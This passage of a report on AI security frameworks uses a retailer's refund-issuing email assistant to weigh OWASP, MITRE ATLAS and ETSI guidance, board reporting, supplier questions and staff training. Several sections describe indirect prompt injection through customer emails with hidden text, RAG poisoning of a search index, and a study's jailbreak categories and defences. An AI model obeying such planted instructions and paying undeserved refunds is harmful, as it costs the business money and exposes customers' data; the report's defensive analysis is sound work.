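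| MITRE ATLAS technique | Indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001) and AI agent tool invocation (AML.T0053) |
| ETSI provision | Withstand attacks (5.1.2-2), limit permissions (5.1.2-6), test before deployment (5.2.5-2) and log actions (5.4.2-1) |
| Controls | Remove invisible text; enforce refund limits in code; pass persistent senders to an employee |
| Test | 300 malicious emails, plus requests that break each limit |
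| Remaining risk | Some undeserved refunds, up to £2,000 a day |

Of the two OWASP entries, prompt injection covers how the thief influences the model, and excessive agency covers why that influence could cost the retailer money. The ATLAS entries add detail about the method. MITRE's *Indirect*, the definition of the first technique, notes that attackers may hide the instructions from the user. The second technique includes reaching tools that users can't normally operate, which fits a shop whose customers have no refund button. MITRE's entry for disguised prompts mentions text in the same colour as its background, which suggests the first control, having the retailer's software delete any text that a human reader couldn't see.

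That control won't stop visible instructions, so the refund code still has to enforce its limits of £50 per refund, one refund per order and £2,000 a day. The team can test these by requesting a £51 refund, a second refund on the same order and a 41st refund of £50 in one day. Because this is ordinary code, it should refuse all three every time.

The model needs a larger test. Suppose that 9 of the 300 malicious emails produce a refund, a success rate of 3%. A thief can keep writing about the same order, and after 100 emails the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. A gang with 400 orders could eventually collect nearly £20,000, though the daily limit would spread the loss over at least ten days.

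The test result therefore suggests another control, which is to have ordinary code pass an order to an employee after three emails. The gang's chance of success on each order would fall to 1 − 0.97^3, or about 9%, and it would get about 35 refunds, worth roughly £1,750. Honest customers who have already written three times would probably prefer to deal with a person.

This estimate assumes that the attempts are independent and that the gang's emails are no better than the testers'. If its emails worked 30% of the time, the gang could collect about £13,000 even with the three-email rule, though the daily limit would still give staff about a week to notice. A manager then has to decide whether to accept that risk, reduce it further, insure against it or remove the refund tool. The decision depends on what the retailer can afford to lose and how much staff time the tool saves, so the manager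 can't get the answer from the frameworks.

### A requirement that doesn't apply and a threat that isn't listed

ETSI requires developers to document where they obtained public training data and how they used it. The retailer counts as a developer, but the diagram has no arrow leading into a model's training. The team can therefore mark the provision as not applicable, with the reason and the date, and ask the model company about the data it trained on. A compliance officer working through the standard without the diagram might spend days on this provision.

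The diagram also shows a threat that the lists don't mention. Two arrows lead to the payment system, one from the refund code and one from the call centre. The code rejects a second refund on the same order, but if it checks only the assistant's own records, a customer could email the assistant, phone the call centre and receive two refunds. An impatient customer might do this without intending fraud.

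None of OWASP's ten entries describes the double refund, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI, but here the model does what its developers intended. The lists omit the lie about a missing parcel, which the attack tree revealed, for the same reason. To fix the double refund, both routes need to check one shared record before paying. That might take a programmer a day, and it could save more money than an expensive filter for malicious emails.

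### Repeating the exercise after a change

Provision 5.1.3-1.1 of the ETSI standard requires a team to revisit its threat model whenever someone adds or changes a setting. Suppose that, six months after launch, the retailer adds old customer emails to the assistant's search index so that the assistant can reuse good answers. Before this change, a malicious email could affect only the conversation it arrived in. Afterward, the assistant might retrieve that email while answering someone else.

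MITRE calls this RAG poisoning. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means fetching documents for a model to use. An attacker can write the email so that it is retrieved whenever a customer asks a particular question. OWASP's entry on weaknesses in document search also becomes more important, because the index used to contain only a public returns policy and now contains private correspondence. The new arrow on the diagram has changed which framework entries apply.

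Leath and Huang (2026) report in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that the security teams they talk to repeatedly tell them about agents that are already in use but have no threat model.

### How good is the evidence from the STRIDE-AI study?

Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their method on a chatbot much like the retailer's. It answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. In their threat model, they identified those emails as a likely route for indirect prompt injection. They then wrote 50 malicious prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each prompt three times.

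They added two defences. One stripped formatting code from retrieved documents, and the other put markers around each email to separate it from the system's instructions. The reported success rate fell from 80% to 15%. With 30 trials in each category, the percentages imply these counts.

| Type of attack | Before | Implied count of 30 | After | Implied count of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempts to bypass the rules | 70% | 21 | 10% | 3 |
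| Instructions split into fragments | 90% | 27 | 20% | 6 |
| Manipulation of the context | 80% | 24 | 15% | 4.5 |
| Role-play | 85% | 25.5 | 20% | 6 |
| Indirect injection through documents | 75% | 22.5 | 10% | 3 |

The figures of 15%, 75% and 85% cannot be exact results from 30 trials, because each implies a fractional number of successes (15% of 30 is 4.5). The overall figure of 15% has the same problem, since it implies 22.5 successes out of 150. Rounding to the nearest 5% would explain all of these figures, but the paper doesn't mention rounding. The individual percentages are less precise than they look, but the fall is too large to be explained by rounding.

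It is also unclear why the defences worked so well, since both apply to retrieved text, yet direct attacks fell from 70% to 10%. The researchers added both defences at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Three runs of one prompt are much less informative than three different prompts. A real attacker would also adapt to the new markers. The researchers acknowledge that they tested one small model in a sandbox and that their scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

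Their risk scores illustrate that last point. Before the defences, they gave indirect injection a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5, for a score of 20. They call this critical in the text, but the caption to their scoring chart limits that label to scores above 20. With the defences in place, they lowered the likelihood to 2, so the score fell to 10, or medium. A likelihood of 3 would have given 15, or high. Their scale defines likelihood by the skill and tools an attack requires, so a success rate of 15% doesn't determine which likelihood is right.

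The experiment is therefore some evidence that the defences work, but very little evidence that the threat modelling before them was useful. The researchers present indirect injection as a risk their method correctly predicted, but they had built the method using OWASP's list, which already included it. To test the method itself, they could have given the same chatbot to several teams, some using STRIDE-AI and some using only a published list, and compared how many real weaknesses each team found.

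## How can a board be informed with the help of a framework?

Whether to accept a few thousand pounds in undeserved refunds is a business decision. In a large company, such decisions can reach the board of directors, and most directors have no training in security.

### What a board decides

A British board usually includes some of the executives who run the company and non-executive directors who supervise them. The non-executives have little time. *Where Are We On Cyber?* (Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse, 2025) quotes one who described having 16 hours a year to oversee an entire company.

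A board makes four main decisions about a system like the assistant. It sets the company's risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk its leaders will accept. It also approves the budget, makes somebody accountable and decides whether to deploy the system. The retailer's board might accept up to £3,000 a month in undeserved refunds, pay employees to recheck a sample of refunds, make the head of customer service accountable for the results and approve the launch.

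A tool that can lose at most £2,000 a day may be too small for the board of a large retailer to discuss. The board could instead set the possible loss above which it wants to approve new tools. But the assistant also handles customers' addresses, and a serious leak could cost far more than the refunds, so the board may still discuss it.

Directors need to know that a stranger's email can influence the assistant and that nobody has a complete fix. Otherwise they may approve the launch believing that the security team will eventually remove the risk. One executive told Opdenbusch and colleagues that if a board is discussing antivirus tools, "you have got a problem". Similarly, directors don't need to know how the search index works or which ATLAS technique a thief would use.

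*Boards Are Falling Short on Cybersecurity* (Proudfoot and Madnick, 2026) advises boards to focus on choosing and overseeing a strong security executive rather than becoming technical experts. This is sensible advice for people with 16 hours a year, but they still have to judge whether the executive's answers are good.

### What a framework adds to a report

A framework can give directors and security staff a shared vocabulary. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026), an interview study, found that the two groups often differ in language and expectations, which frustrates both. If the retailer's reports use "prompt injection" in OWASP's sense, a director can look the term up and recognise it in a supplier's report. This only works for a handful of terms, because directors can't be expected to memorise ten risks and 72 provisions for a quarterly meeting.

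A framework is probably more valuable as a reference point from outside the company. Opdenbusch and colleagues found that security chiefs largely decide what the board hears, and that some even train the directors who are supposed to challenge them. A published framework gives directors questions that the security chief didn't write. A director who knows that ETSI requires testing before deployment can ask how many malicious emails the testers sent and how many worked. Boards also like to see how they compare with competitors, which OWASP's list can't show because it only describes risks.

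Reports that follow the same structure each quarter are easier to compare. A director may notice if the success rate of test attacks rises from 3% to 8%, or if a line about testing disappears. The framework's codes may change between reports, as OWASP's did in 2026, so it is safer to organise the report under plain headings and put the codes, with their year, at the end.

Finally, a framework can help a board record its diligence. The minutes can show which risks the directors considered, what they asked and why they accepted the risks that remained. This record is useful after an incident, and to a new director who wants to know why the refund limit is £50.

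A company can end up keeping that record only for show. Niemann, of the accounting firm EY, reports that 73% of the Fortune 100 companies in its analysis disclosed in 2025 that they were aligned with an outside security framework, up from 4% in 2019. The increase shows that companies think investors want to read such disclosures, but not that any director used the framework to make a decision.

### The NACD-ISA handbook

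The best-known American guide for boards is the *Director's Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight*, whose fifth edition came out in 2026. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) publishes it with the Internet Security Alliance (ISA), an industry group whose board consists mainly of companies' security chiefs. The handbook has six principles.

| Principle | What the retailer's board might do |
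|---|---|
| 1. Treat cybersecurity as a strategic risk | Discuss fraud and leaks at the meeting that approves the assistant |
| 2. Monitor legal and disclosure implications | Ask whom the company must tell if addresses leak |
| 3. Establish oversight structures and access to expertise | Give the detailed questions to the audit committee and let it hire an adviser |
| 4. Adopt an enterprise framework for managing cyber risk | Set the risk appetite for bad refunds in pounds |
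| 5. Guide risk measurement and reporting | Ask for the same figures every quarter |
| 6. Encourage systemic resilience and collaboration | Ask what happens if the model company's service fails |

The principles are general, so most of the practical help is in the 15 "tools" that follow them. Tool E, by Gregory Touhill of Carnegie Mellon University, is a discussion guide for decisions about AI. It has 25 entries, most of them questions about strategy, oversight, regulation and security. The most useful questions for the retailer are whether the company has hardened its AI systems against prompt injection, how it limits the data that agents can reach, and what it will do if the system fails. Touhill also includes the risks of not using AI, which a security team might leave out.

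The guide repeats its questions about the riskiest vendors and about the governance implications of AI. It also has no sample answers, so a director may not know what a good answer sounds like. Some of the other tools have sample answers, but these aren't much help. For example, a manager asked how the company measures its financial exposure to ransomware could reply, "We employ quantified risk assessments aligned with enterprise risk appetite." The director would still not know how much the company could lose.

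Tool K covers metrics for boards. It groups its questions under the threats a company faces, its possible financial losses, the maturity of its security programme, its suppliers, and whether it considers cyber risk in business decisions. One question is which controls reduce the most risk per dollar spent. At the retailer, the answer might be the shared record of refunds.

Tool L, also by Touhill, gives an example of board reporting. The board gets a two-page memo and a dashboard at every meeting, a 30-minute workshop each quarter, and a one-page update within 24 hours of a decision that an incident is material. The suggested metrics have targets. For example, fewer than 5% of critical vulnerabilities should be more than 30 days old, and fewer than 2% of employees should click on a test phishing email.

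None of these metrics is specific to AI. The retailer could meet every target while its assistant was paying thieves, so it would need to add metrics of its own, such as the share of malicious test emails that succeed and the value of undeserved refunds.

### What does "independently validated" mean?

NACD says the handbook's principles have been "independently validated" and have improved security outcomes. A press release from the Internet Security Alliance, *MIT Research Documents Effectiveness of Consensus Cyber Risk Oversight Principles*, cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC and a simulation from MIT as evidence for this.

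Internet Security Alliance's *ISA as a Leader in Cyber Practice* includes a passage from the survey in which respondents said that growing board involvement had helped in several ways, including a 24% boost in security spending. This was their opinion of board involvement in general, and the passage doesn't compare companies that followed the principles with companies that didn't. Higher spending also doesn't always improve security. One security chief told Opdenbusch and colleagues about having to explain to a board that he or she needed less money and more challenge.

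A more striking claim, that organisations following the principles will have 85% fewer incidents, comes from the simulation, which Zeijlemaker (2022) describes in *As cyber attacks increase, here's how CEOs can improve cyber resilience*. The MIT team used data from a single Fortune 500 company to simulate 60 months under each of two invented chief executives. One complies reasonably with security standards, keeps costs down and reacts to problems as they come. The other has adopted the principles and anticipates threats. The second executive had up to 85% fewer incidents, but the press release leaves out the words "up to", and nobody observed such a fall at a real company.

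The bigger problem is that the second executive in the simulation had good habits built in from the start. The simulation may show that a company that acts early suffers less than one that acts late, which is plausible, but it can't show that reading the principles will lead directors to make their company act early. It also covered chief executives rather than boards, and used a 2021 version of the principles that had no separate principle on legal and disclosure matters.

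The research is not fully independent either. World Economic Forum (2021) lists the Forum, NACD, the ISA and PwC as the creators of the 2021 version of the principles. PwC also ran the survey, though perhaps before it worked on the principles, and the Forum published Zeijlemaker's article. However, MIT was not one of the creators, and Zeijlemaker qualifies the finding by saying that the value of the principles appeared "in these simulations". The ISA claims much more, calling its practices "proven to create tangible, positive security outcomes". The principles are reasonable advice, but this research doesn't prove that they work.

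### The UK's guidance for boards

The British equivalent, the *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) from the NCSC and the UK's technology department, is much shorter. It lists 22 actions for directors of medium and large organisations, grouped under risk management, strategy, people, incidents, and assurance and oversight.

Sixteen of the 22 actions are for directors to "gain assurance" of something, such as that the company has a plan for recovering from an incident. This suits non-executive directors, who don't need to attack the assistant themselves but should see evidence that somebody has. However, the Code defines assurance as "confidence or verification", and a persuasive manager can inspire confidence without verifying anything. Directors would do better to insist on verification for anything that could seriously harm the company.

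The Code also asks directors to define the company's risk appetite, require formal reports at least every quarter, and choose metrics and set a tolerance for each. A tolerance is the level at which somebody has to act, such as £3,000 a month in undeserved refunds. Opdenbusch and colleagues found that risk appetite often stayed abstract in boardrooms, and tolerances are a good way to make it concrete.

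None of the governance code's 22 actions mentions AI, but the government expects organisations that use its AI security code to follow the governance code too. At the retailer, the security team would use the AI code or the ETSI standard, and the directors would use the governance code.

NCSC's *Cyber Security Board Toolkit* gives more detailed advice and makes clear that the board remains accountable for cyber risk when a company outsources the work. The government has also been writing to companies directly. *Cyber governance and directors' duties* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that an open letter asked boards to make cyber risk a regular agenda item. The British Retail Consortium's *Ministers and NCSC letter to boards and directors* lists using the Code first among three urgent steps for businesses.

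Security chiefs have their own guidance in NCSC's *Engaging with Boards to improve the management of cyber security risk*, which covers understanding the audience and communicating clearly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Board-CISO Mismatch on Cyber Responsibility, NCSC Research Finds* quotes the centre's Sarah Lyons, who considers it the security chief's job to bridge the gap with the board. She is right about writing the reports, but even a clear report achieves little if the directors don't question it. The Code therefore calls for directors to take training themselves.

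### Turning a framework item into a decision

The report's writer can put a framework item into business terms by answering seven questions about it. The answers below are for ETSI's provision on permissions, 5.1.2-6.

| Question | Answer at the retailer |
|---|---|
| What could happen? | The assistant pays a refund to a thief |
| What would it cost, or whom would it harm? | The company could lose up to £2,000 a day |
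| What control is there now? | The tool can't pay into a new bank account, and ordinary code enforces the refund limits |
| What is the evidence that it works? | The code refused every test request that broke a limit |
| What risk remains? | Undeserved refunds within the limits |
| Who owns the risk? | The head of customer service |
| What should the board decide? | Whether to accept these losses in return for the staff time saved |

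The question about evidence is usually the hardest. A policy that restricts the tool's permissions shows what the company intended, but it takes a test, such as a refused £51 request, to show what the code does. The report should identify any control that nobody has tested.

The owner should have the authority to change or stop the tool, and preferably also benefit from it. If the head of customer service gets the savings while the security chief answers for the losses, neither has much reason to weigh the savings against the losses.

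An item that needs no decision from the board can usually go to a committee or an appendix. Several items may describe the same event, and a director needs only one account of it. For example, the retailer's threat model matched the malicious email to two OWASP entries, two ATLAS techniques and four ETSI provisions.

### A bad report and a better one

A security team that skipped this translation might send the board the following.

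| Item | Status | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM01:2026 | Amber | Steady |
| OWASP LLM03:2026 | Amber | Improving |
| ATLAS AML.T0051.001 | Amber | Steady |
| ETSI 5.1.2-6 | Green | Steady |
| ETSI 5.2.5-2 | Green | Steady |

Even if every entry in the table is accurate, a director can't tell from it what the company might lose. The first and third items are largely the same problem, prompt injection, counted twice. The last item, testing, could be green whether the team sent 20 malicious emails or 300. The table gives a director little to ask about except when the amber items will turn green, and the prompt injection items may never do so.

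A half-page report on the same assistant could read as follows, with invented figures for its costs and savings.

> **Customer-service assistant: report to the board, December.** We ask the board to let the assistant keep issuing refunds of up to £50 until June, which saves about £90,000 a year in staff time. A thief can write an email that makes the assistant refund an ineligible order, and no known defence stops this completely. Our software therefore allows only one refund per order and £2,000 of refunds a day, and it passes a customer to an employee after three emails. In November we sent the assistant 300 malicious emails, and nine produced a refund. At that rate, a gang with 400 orders would steal about £1,750. If its emails worked ten times as often as ours, it would steal about £13,000 over a week. The software refused every request that broke a limit, but no outside company has tested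 the assistant yet. Employees also rechecked 100 of November's 1,000 automatic refunds, which averaged £30. Two were undeserved, which suggests a total loss of about £600. We propose that if losses exceed £3,000 in a month, the head of customer service will switch off automatic refunds and tell the board. A leak of customers' addresses is less likely but more serious, and the audit committee will report on it in January. (References: OWASP LLM01 and LLM03, 2026; ETSI EN 304 223, provisions 5.1.2-6 and 5.2.5-2.)

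A director with no technical training could find a weakness in this plan that nobody could have found in the table of codes. The gang might finish within a week, but employees only add up the losses once a month, so they could notice too late that the losses had passed the £3,000 limit. Weekly checks would be a cheap improvement.

Another director might ask how reliable the £600 figure is. It comes from two refunds in a sample of 100, so at the usual 95% confidence the true loss could be from about £70 to £2,100. Even the top of that range is below the proposed limit, so the board can reasonably decide without a larger sample.

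### Two risks that both score 10

Touhill's example report also includes a heat map, or risk matrix, a grid that places a company's top five risks by likelihood and impact and usually colours them from green to red. Many companies multiply the two ratings to give each risk a single score, as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do, but risks with equal scores can call for very different decisions.

Suppose a retailer's customers often claim falsely that a parcel never arrived. The retailer rates these false claims 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and rates a large leak of customers' addresses 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Multiplying the ratings gives both risks a score of 10. Their average yearly losses are also nearly the same if the false claims cost about £1,000 a week, or £52,000 a year, and the leak has a 5% chance each year of costing £1 million, which averages £50,000 a year.

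Because the lies cost a similar amount every week, managers can budget for them and look for a cheaper alternative, with little need to involve the board. If checking the courier's records costs £20,000 a year and prevents most of the lies, managers should pay for the check, and they will know within a month or two whether it works.

The leak will probably cost nothing this year or next, and a year without a leak is very weak evidence that the controls work. The board has to ask whether the company could survive a £1 million loss, whether its insurance would pay, and who would tell the customers. It might also decide that the assistant shouldn't have access to addresses. A report that gave only the two scores would leave out the reason for treating these risks differently.

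A matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one, as the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

One cause is that each rating covers a wide band. For example, a likelihood of 2 might mean a 1% to 10% chance in a year, and a 3 might mean 10% to 50%. An impact of 3 might mean a loss of £10,000 to £100,000, and a 4 might mean £100,000 to £1 million.

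| Risk (invented) | Chance in a year | Loss | Score | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | £11,000 | 3 × 3 = 9 | £1,210 |
| B | 9% | £900,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 | £81,000 |

Risk A scores higher, although risk B costs about 67 times as much on average. The example is deliberately extreme, with A near the bottom of its bands and B near the top of its own.

Risk matrices are still popular because they are quick to draw and don't require loss data. They can help a team sort 40 threats into those worth discussing and those that can wait. For the few threats that reach the board, the report should state likelihood and impact separately, in words or in money.

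### Estimates in money

NACD recommends estimating risk in money wherever possible. One well-known method is FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which estimates how often a loss will happen and how large it will be, and multiplies the two. Each estimate is normally a range rather than a single figure. Nick Sanna, who wrote Tool K with two others, founded the institute that promotes FAIR and is president of SAFE Security, which sells software for such estimates. He therefore has an interest in boards asking for them.

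There is still a strong case for estimating risk in money, because directors already use it to compare a new warehouse with a new website, and a colour rating can't be subtracted from £90,000 of savings. An estimate in pounds also helps the company choose how much insurance to buy. Opdenbusch and colleagues cite a study of 45 leaders of US healthcare organisations, whose boards wanted cost estimates for cyber risks. Yet CPO Magazine's *From Boardroom Accountability to Cyber Readiness* reports from a PwC survey that only 16% of organisations significantly measure the financial impact of cyber risks.

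A shortage of data may be part of the reason. *Discerning Cyber Risk* (Clare and Coggeshall, 2026) describes earlier studies of how cyber incidents affect shareholders as largely "anecdote-driven". There is probably even less data on losses from AI assistants. OWASP's incident records are little help, because most of their sources list software flaws rather than losses.

The retailer's estimate covers a wide range because it has little data. Its tests suggest that one gang would take between £1,750 and £13,000, but nobody knows how many gangs will try. If between one and ten try each year, the yearly loss is between £1,750 and £130,000. The top of that range is about 74 times the bottom, so the losses may or may not exceed the £90,000 the refund tool saves.

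An analyst can work out how many successful gangs a year would wipe out the savings, which is about seven at £13,000 each. This is more honest than picking a figure in the middle, such as £41,300, which the board might trust more than the word "amber" even though it depends on a guess. Directors can't know the number of gangs either, but they can judge whether seven is likely and agree to stop the tool long before the seventh.

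Some harm doesn't fit into an estimate of the company's losses. If the assistant reveals the address of a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner, the retailer might pay only a modest settlement even though the customer is in danger. The report should describe such harm separately, so that a small estimated loss doesn't make it look unimportant.

### What do directors understand about cyber risk?

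Directors are paying attention to AI. *NACD Quarterly Survey* (Sikora, 2026) reports answers from 132 directors of US public companies in the second half of June. Asked to choose up to five top business issues on their board's agenda for the upcoming quarter, 65% chose AI, up from 27% in early 2025, and 43% chose cybersecurity threats. The evidence for the claim in the article's subheading, that boards' AI focus "centers on cybersecurity", is a handful of written comments. The percentages can't show this, because a director could choose AI while thinking only of growth.

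Many directors also want better information. In NACD's 2025 surveys, 43% of 158 public-company respondents and 56% of 85 private-company respondents said it was "very" or "extremely important" to improve management's reporting to the board as part of cyber oversight. NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025), part of the same research, found that respondents had become more confident in their boards' oversight and in their own abilities. However, confidence is a poor measure of understanding, and neither survey tested what directors knew.

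PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries and found that they considered their organisations least prepared for attacks on AI systems. PwC sells advice on such problems, and not all the respondents were directors.

In the first half of 2021, Opdenbusch and colleagues interviewed 18 people at or close to the top of very large British companies, including executives, non-executive directors, security chiefs and consultants. Most described the budget as the only real decision that boards made about cyber risk. One security chief had lost count of how often directors asked whether the budget and the pace were right. Seven participants mentioned risk appetite, but none explained how a board had set it.

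The study concludes that directors often avoid basic questions for fear of exposing their ignorance. The finding is believable, but it rests on comments from four of the 18 participants, two of whom were non-executive directors. Many participants came through contacts of the NCSC, so they may be more interested in security than most. The interviews were also done before generative AI was common in business.

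Opdenbusch and colleagues also cite an analysis of 208 sessions of a security board game, 44 of which included board members. The analysis found no significant difference in how well players with different backgrounds made decisions. This is mildly encouraging for non-specialists, although a game gives its players clear information and limited options, which a real board may not have.

None of these surveys and studies tested whether an AI security framework helps a board. Opdenbusch and colleagues found almost no research with board members on cybersecurity of any kind, so such a test may not exist yet. A simple version could randomly assign directors to read one of three reports on the same assistant: the table of codes, the half-page report, or the half-page report with every trace of the frameworks removed. Researchers could then ask each director what the company might lose and what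 the board should do. If the last two groups did equally well, any benefit over the table would have come from plain writing rather than from the frameworks.

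## How do frameworks help staff, buyers and users?

An employee at the retailer has to decide whether to paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot. A manager may have to choose between two suppliers, and a customer has to decide whether to believe what the assistant tells her about returns. Few people in these positions will read a security standard or see a board report, so somebody has to turn the relevant parts of the standards into rules for staff, questions for buyers and notices for users.

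### Rules for staff

ETSI requires organisations to cover AI security in staff training and to tailor that training to each person's role. The retailer's programmers would learn to enforce refund limits in ordinary code. The employees who approve large refunds would learn not to rely on the assistant's summary alone, because an email can contain text they can't see.

But the standard has no rule on what staff may type into a chatbot, which is probably the decision they make most often. In its guidance for small businesses, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, advises them to define which data must stay out of AI tools and to remove details that identify a person. In one of its examples, from early 2025, a contractor uploaded the names, contact details and health records of people in a government programme to an AI system.

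The retailer's rule could be: "Use only the chatbot the company provides. Before you paste in a customer's email, delete the name, address and order number." The first sentence matters because some providers train their models on what users enter, depending on the subscription and settings.

A strict rule can backfire, though. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from 'shadow AI'* reports that employees often turn to unapproved tools because the approved ones don't meet their needs or the policy is unclear. The NCSC advises finding out why people do this and offering them secure alternatives, according to ITPro's *You cannot manage what you do not know*.

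Staff also need to know when to distrust an answer. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a lawyer who submitted a court document in 2025 without checking the cases it cited, which an AI tool had made up. The lawyer lost the right to run a law practice. Checking every output would take up much of the time that AI saves, so the retailer could require a check only when an answer will lead to a payment or go to a customer.

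ETSI recommends encouraging employees to report security risks. Examples such as "tell us if the assistant shows you another customer's address" would make this advice easier to follow.

### Notices for users

These are ETSI's main provisions on what to tell end-users, whether employees or customers.

| Subject | Provision | Status | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 5.1.4-5 | Recommended | Tell employees not to let the assistant decide whether a customer is a fraudster |
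| Use of data | 5.3.1-1 | Required | Tell customers who can read their emails |
| Known limitations | 5.3.1-2.1 | Required | Say that the assistant sometimes gets the returns policy wrong |
| Unresolved threats | 5.1.3-2 | Required | Say that other people may be able to mislead it |
| Model updates | 5.2.3-4 | Required | Announce a new model before switching to it |
| Help after an incident | 5.3.1-3 | Recommended | Help customers whose addresses have leaked |

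The retailer may struggle to give notice of model updates, because the standard requires the model company to tell the retailer only about security updates. It would need a clause in its contract to hear about other changes in time. A customer who wants one refund has little use for such notice, but the employees who check the assistant's work need it more, since a new model may make new kinds of mistake.

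The provision on data requires operators to explain "where and how their data will be used, accessed and stored". On the retailer's contact page, this might become:

> We keep your email for 90 days. Our staff and the company that runs our AI model can read it, but neither of us uses it to train AI. You can reply "delete" to have it deleted sooner.

The provision on limitations might become:

> An AI assistant answers these emails, and it sometimes gets our returns policy wrong. Check the policy page before you post anything back, or ask for a person.

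The second notice is easy to write, but the first requires somebody to find out what the model company stores and make sure that "delete" also removes the copies in the logs.

Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* and found that security and privacy information rarely influenced participants' decisions to start using a tool. Participants often thought the information was incomplete or not credible, and relied on rough signs such as popularity instead.

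Kwesi (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, asked 354 Americans about imagined uses of chatbots for emotional support. The option to delete what they had said reassured them most. They found opting out of training less reassuring and harder to understand. Many still doubted that the controls would work as promised. A delete button that leaves copies behind could be just as reassuring, so users' reassurance doesn't show that a control protects them.

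### Questions for suppliers

Buyers can start with published guides. The Australian government's *Questions to ask AI suppliers* (2026) pairs its questions with what to check for in the answers and what to get in writing. *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026) also describes strong answers. It comes from GovRAMP, which lists vetted cloud products for US public bodies.

The two guides fill some of each other's gaps. The Australian guide includes questions about testing and incident reporting, which GovRAMP leaves out, while GovRAMP's questions deal more directly with what the AI can do without human confirmation. Neither mentions prompt injection. The questions below draw on both guides and on the ETSI standard. The answers are invented examples of what suppliers of a customer-service chatbot might say.

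| Question | Strong answer | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| How have you tested it against malicious emails? | "We sent 300 to the current version, and nine worked. Here is the report, and you can run your own test." | "We test rigorously, and we have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate." |
| What can it do without a person's approval? | "It can look up the sender's orders and pay refunds up to a limit you set. Ordinary code enforces the limit." | "It only does what you tell it to." |
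| Does anyone train AI on our data? | "No. The contract rules it out for us and for the model company." | "We take privacy very seriously." |
| How long do you keep our customers' emails? | "Thirty days, including logs and backups. We confirm deletion in writing." | "As long as we need them to improve the service." |
| How soon will you tell us about an incident? | "Within 24 hours of finding it, even if we are still investigating." | "As soon as our investigation is complete." |
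| What happens when the model changes? | "You get 30 days' notice and a test version, and you can go back to the old model." | "You always get the latest model automatically." |
| Can we turn the AI off? | "Yes. Emails then go straight to your staff." | "AI is built into everything we do." |

Some of the weak answers sound like benefits. For example, a buyer might welcome automatic updates without realising that they make earlier test results out of date. GovRAMP suggests asking for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and other existing documents to spare suppliers another questionnaire. This is reasonable, but a certificate doesn't replace test results. GovRAMP also advises speaking to an engineer who knows how the product works rather than a salesperson.

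Even good answers can be hard to compare. Suppose one supplier reports nine successful attacks out of 300 emails and another reports none out of 20. Twenty emails are too few to show that the second product is safer. Each supplier also wrote its own test emails, and one set may have been much easier to resist. The retailer would learn more by sending the same 300 emails to both products. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation's *AI Guidance procure with purpose* similarly advises public bodies to focus on what a system produces in practice, since suppliers rarely give access to a model's internal workings.

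Sometimes buyers don't know that they are buying AI. The UK government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* notes that AI is increasingly common in services that aren't sold as AI, and suggests that buyers may wish to make suppliers declare it. The retailer could ask the company that runs its call centre whether it uses AI.

### Organisations without a security team

A small business with four employees won't work through 72 provisions or send 300 emails. In a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey of small business owners, nearly 88% already used AI tools, and 54% used them without any formal guidelines.

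The Australian guidance is a realistic minimum for such businesses. New Zealand's cyber security agency helped to write it and published it on 14 January (NCSC-NZ, 2026). The guidance ends with a nine-item checklist that covers what information is safe to share, where the tool stores it, who owns it, whether the vendor trains on it, how to check outputs and what to do after an incident.

However, none of the nine items concerns what the tool can do. A florist who let an assistant read her email and pay her invoices could tick every box. She should add a tenth item: "I know what this tool can do without asking me." The checklist also treats a vendor's use of a recognised security framework as a sign of commitment. That is weak evidence, but she may have no way to get anything better.

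A small-business owner may have an outside company that looks after her computers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), a short guide to attacks by criminals who use AI, refers small businesses to a list of questions to ask such companies.

### Does security training change behaviour?

Most research on security training concerns phishing emails rather than AI tools, and its results are discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. They randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of training or to none, and sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails. Anyone in a training group who clicked the link immediately saw a lesson.

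The training lowered the failure rate by only about two percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, since some fooled 1% or 2% of employees and others 30%. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which means many people can hardly have read the lesson. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

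In *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined the results of 69 studies. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar predictors of behaviour by 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. It improved behaviour itself by 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. They describe this as a "clear inability" of current training to change behaviour, which is too strong because the interval includes a large benefit as well as no effect.

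Cybersecurity Dive reports that researchers at ETH Zurich attributed most of the benefit of phishing training to regular reminders of the danger, and that even the most susceptible employees found the lessons unhelpful. If the researchers are right, following ETSI's recommendation to send staff security updates through several channels may do more good than an annual course.

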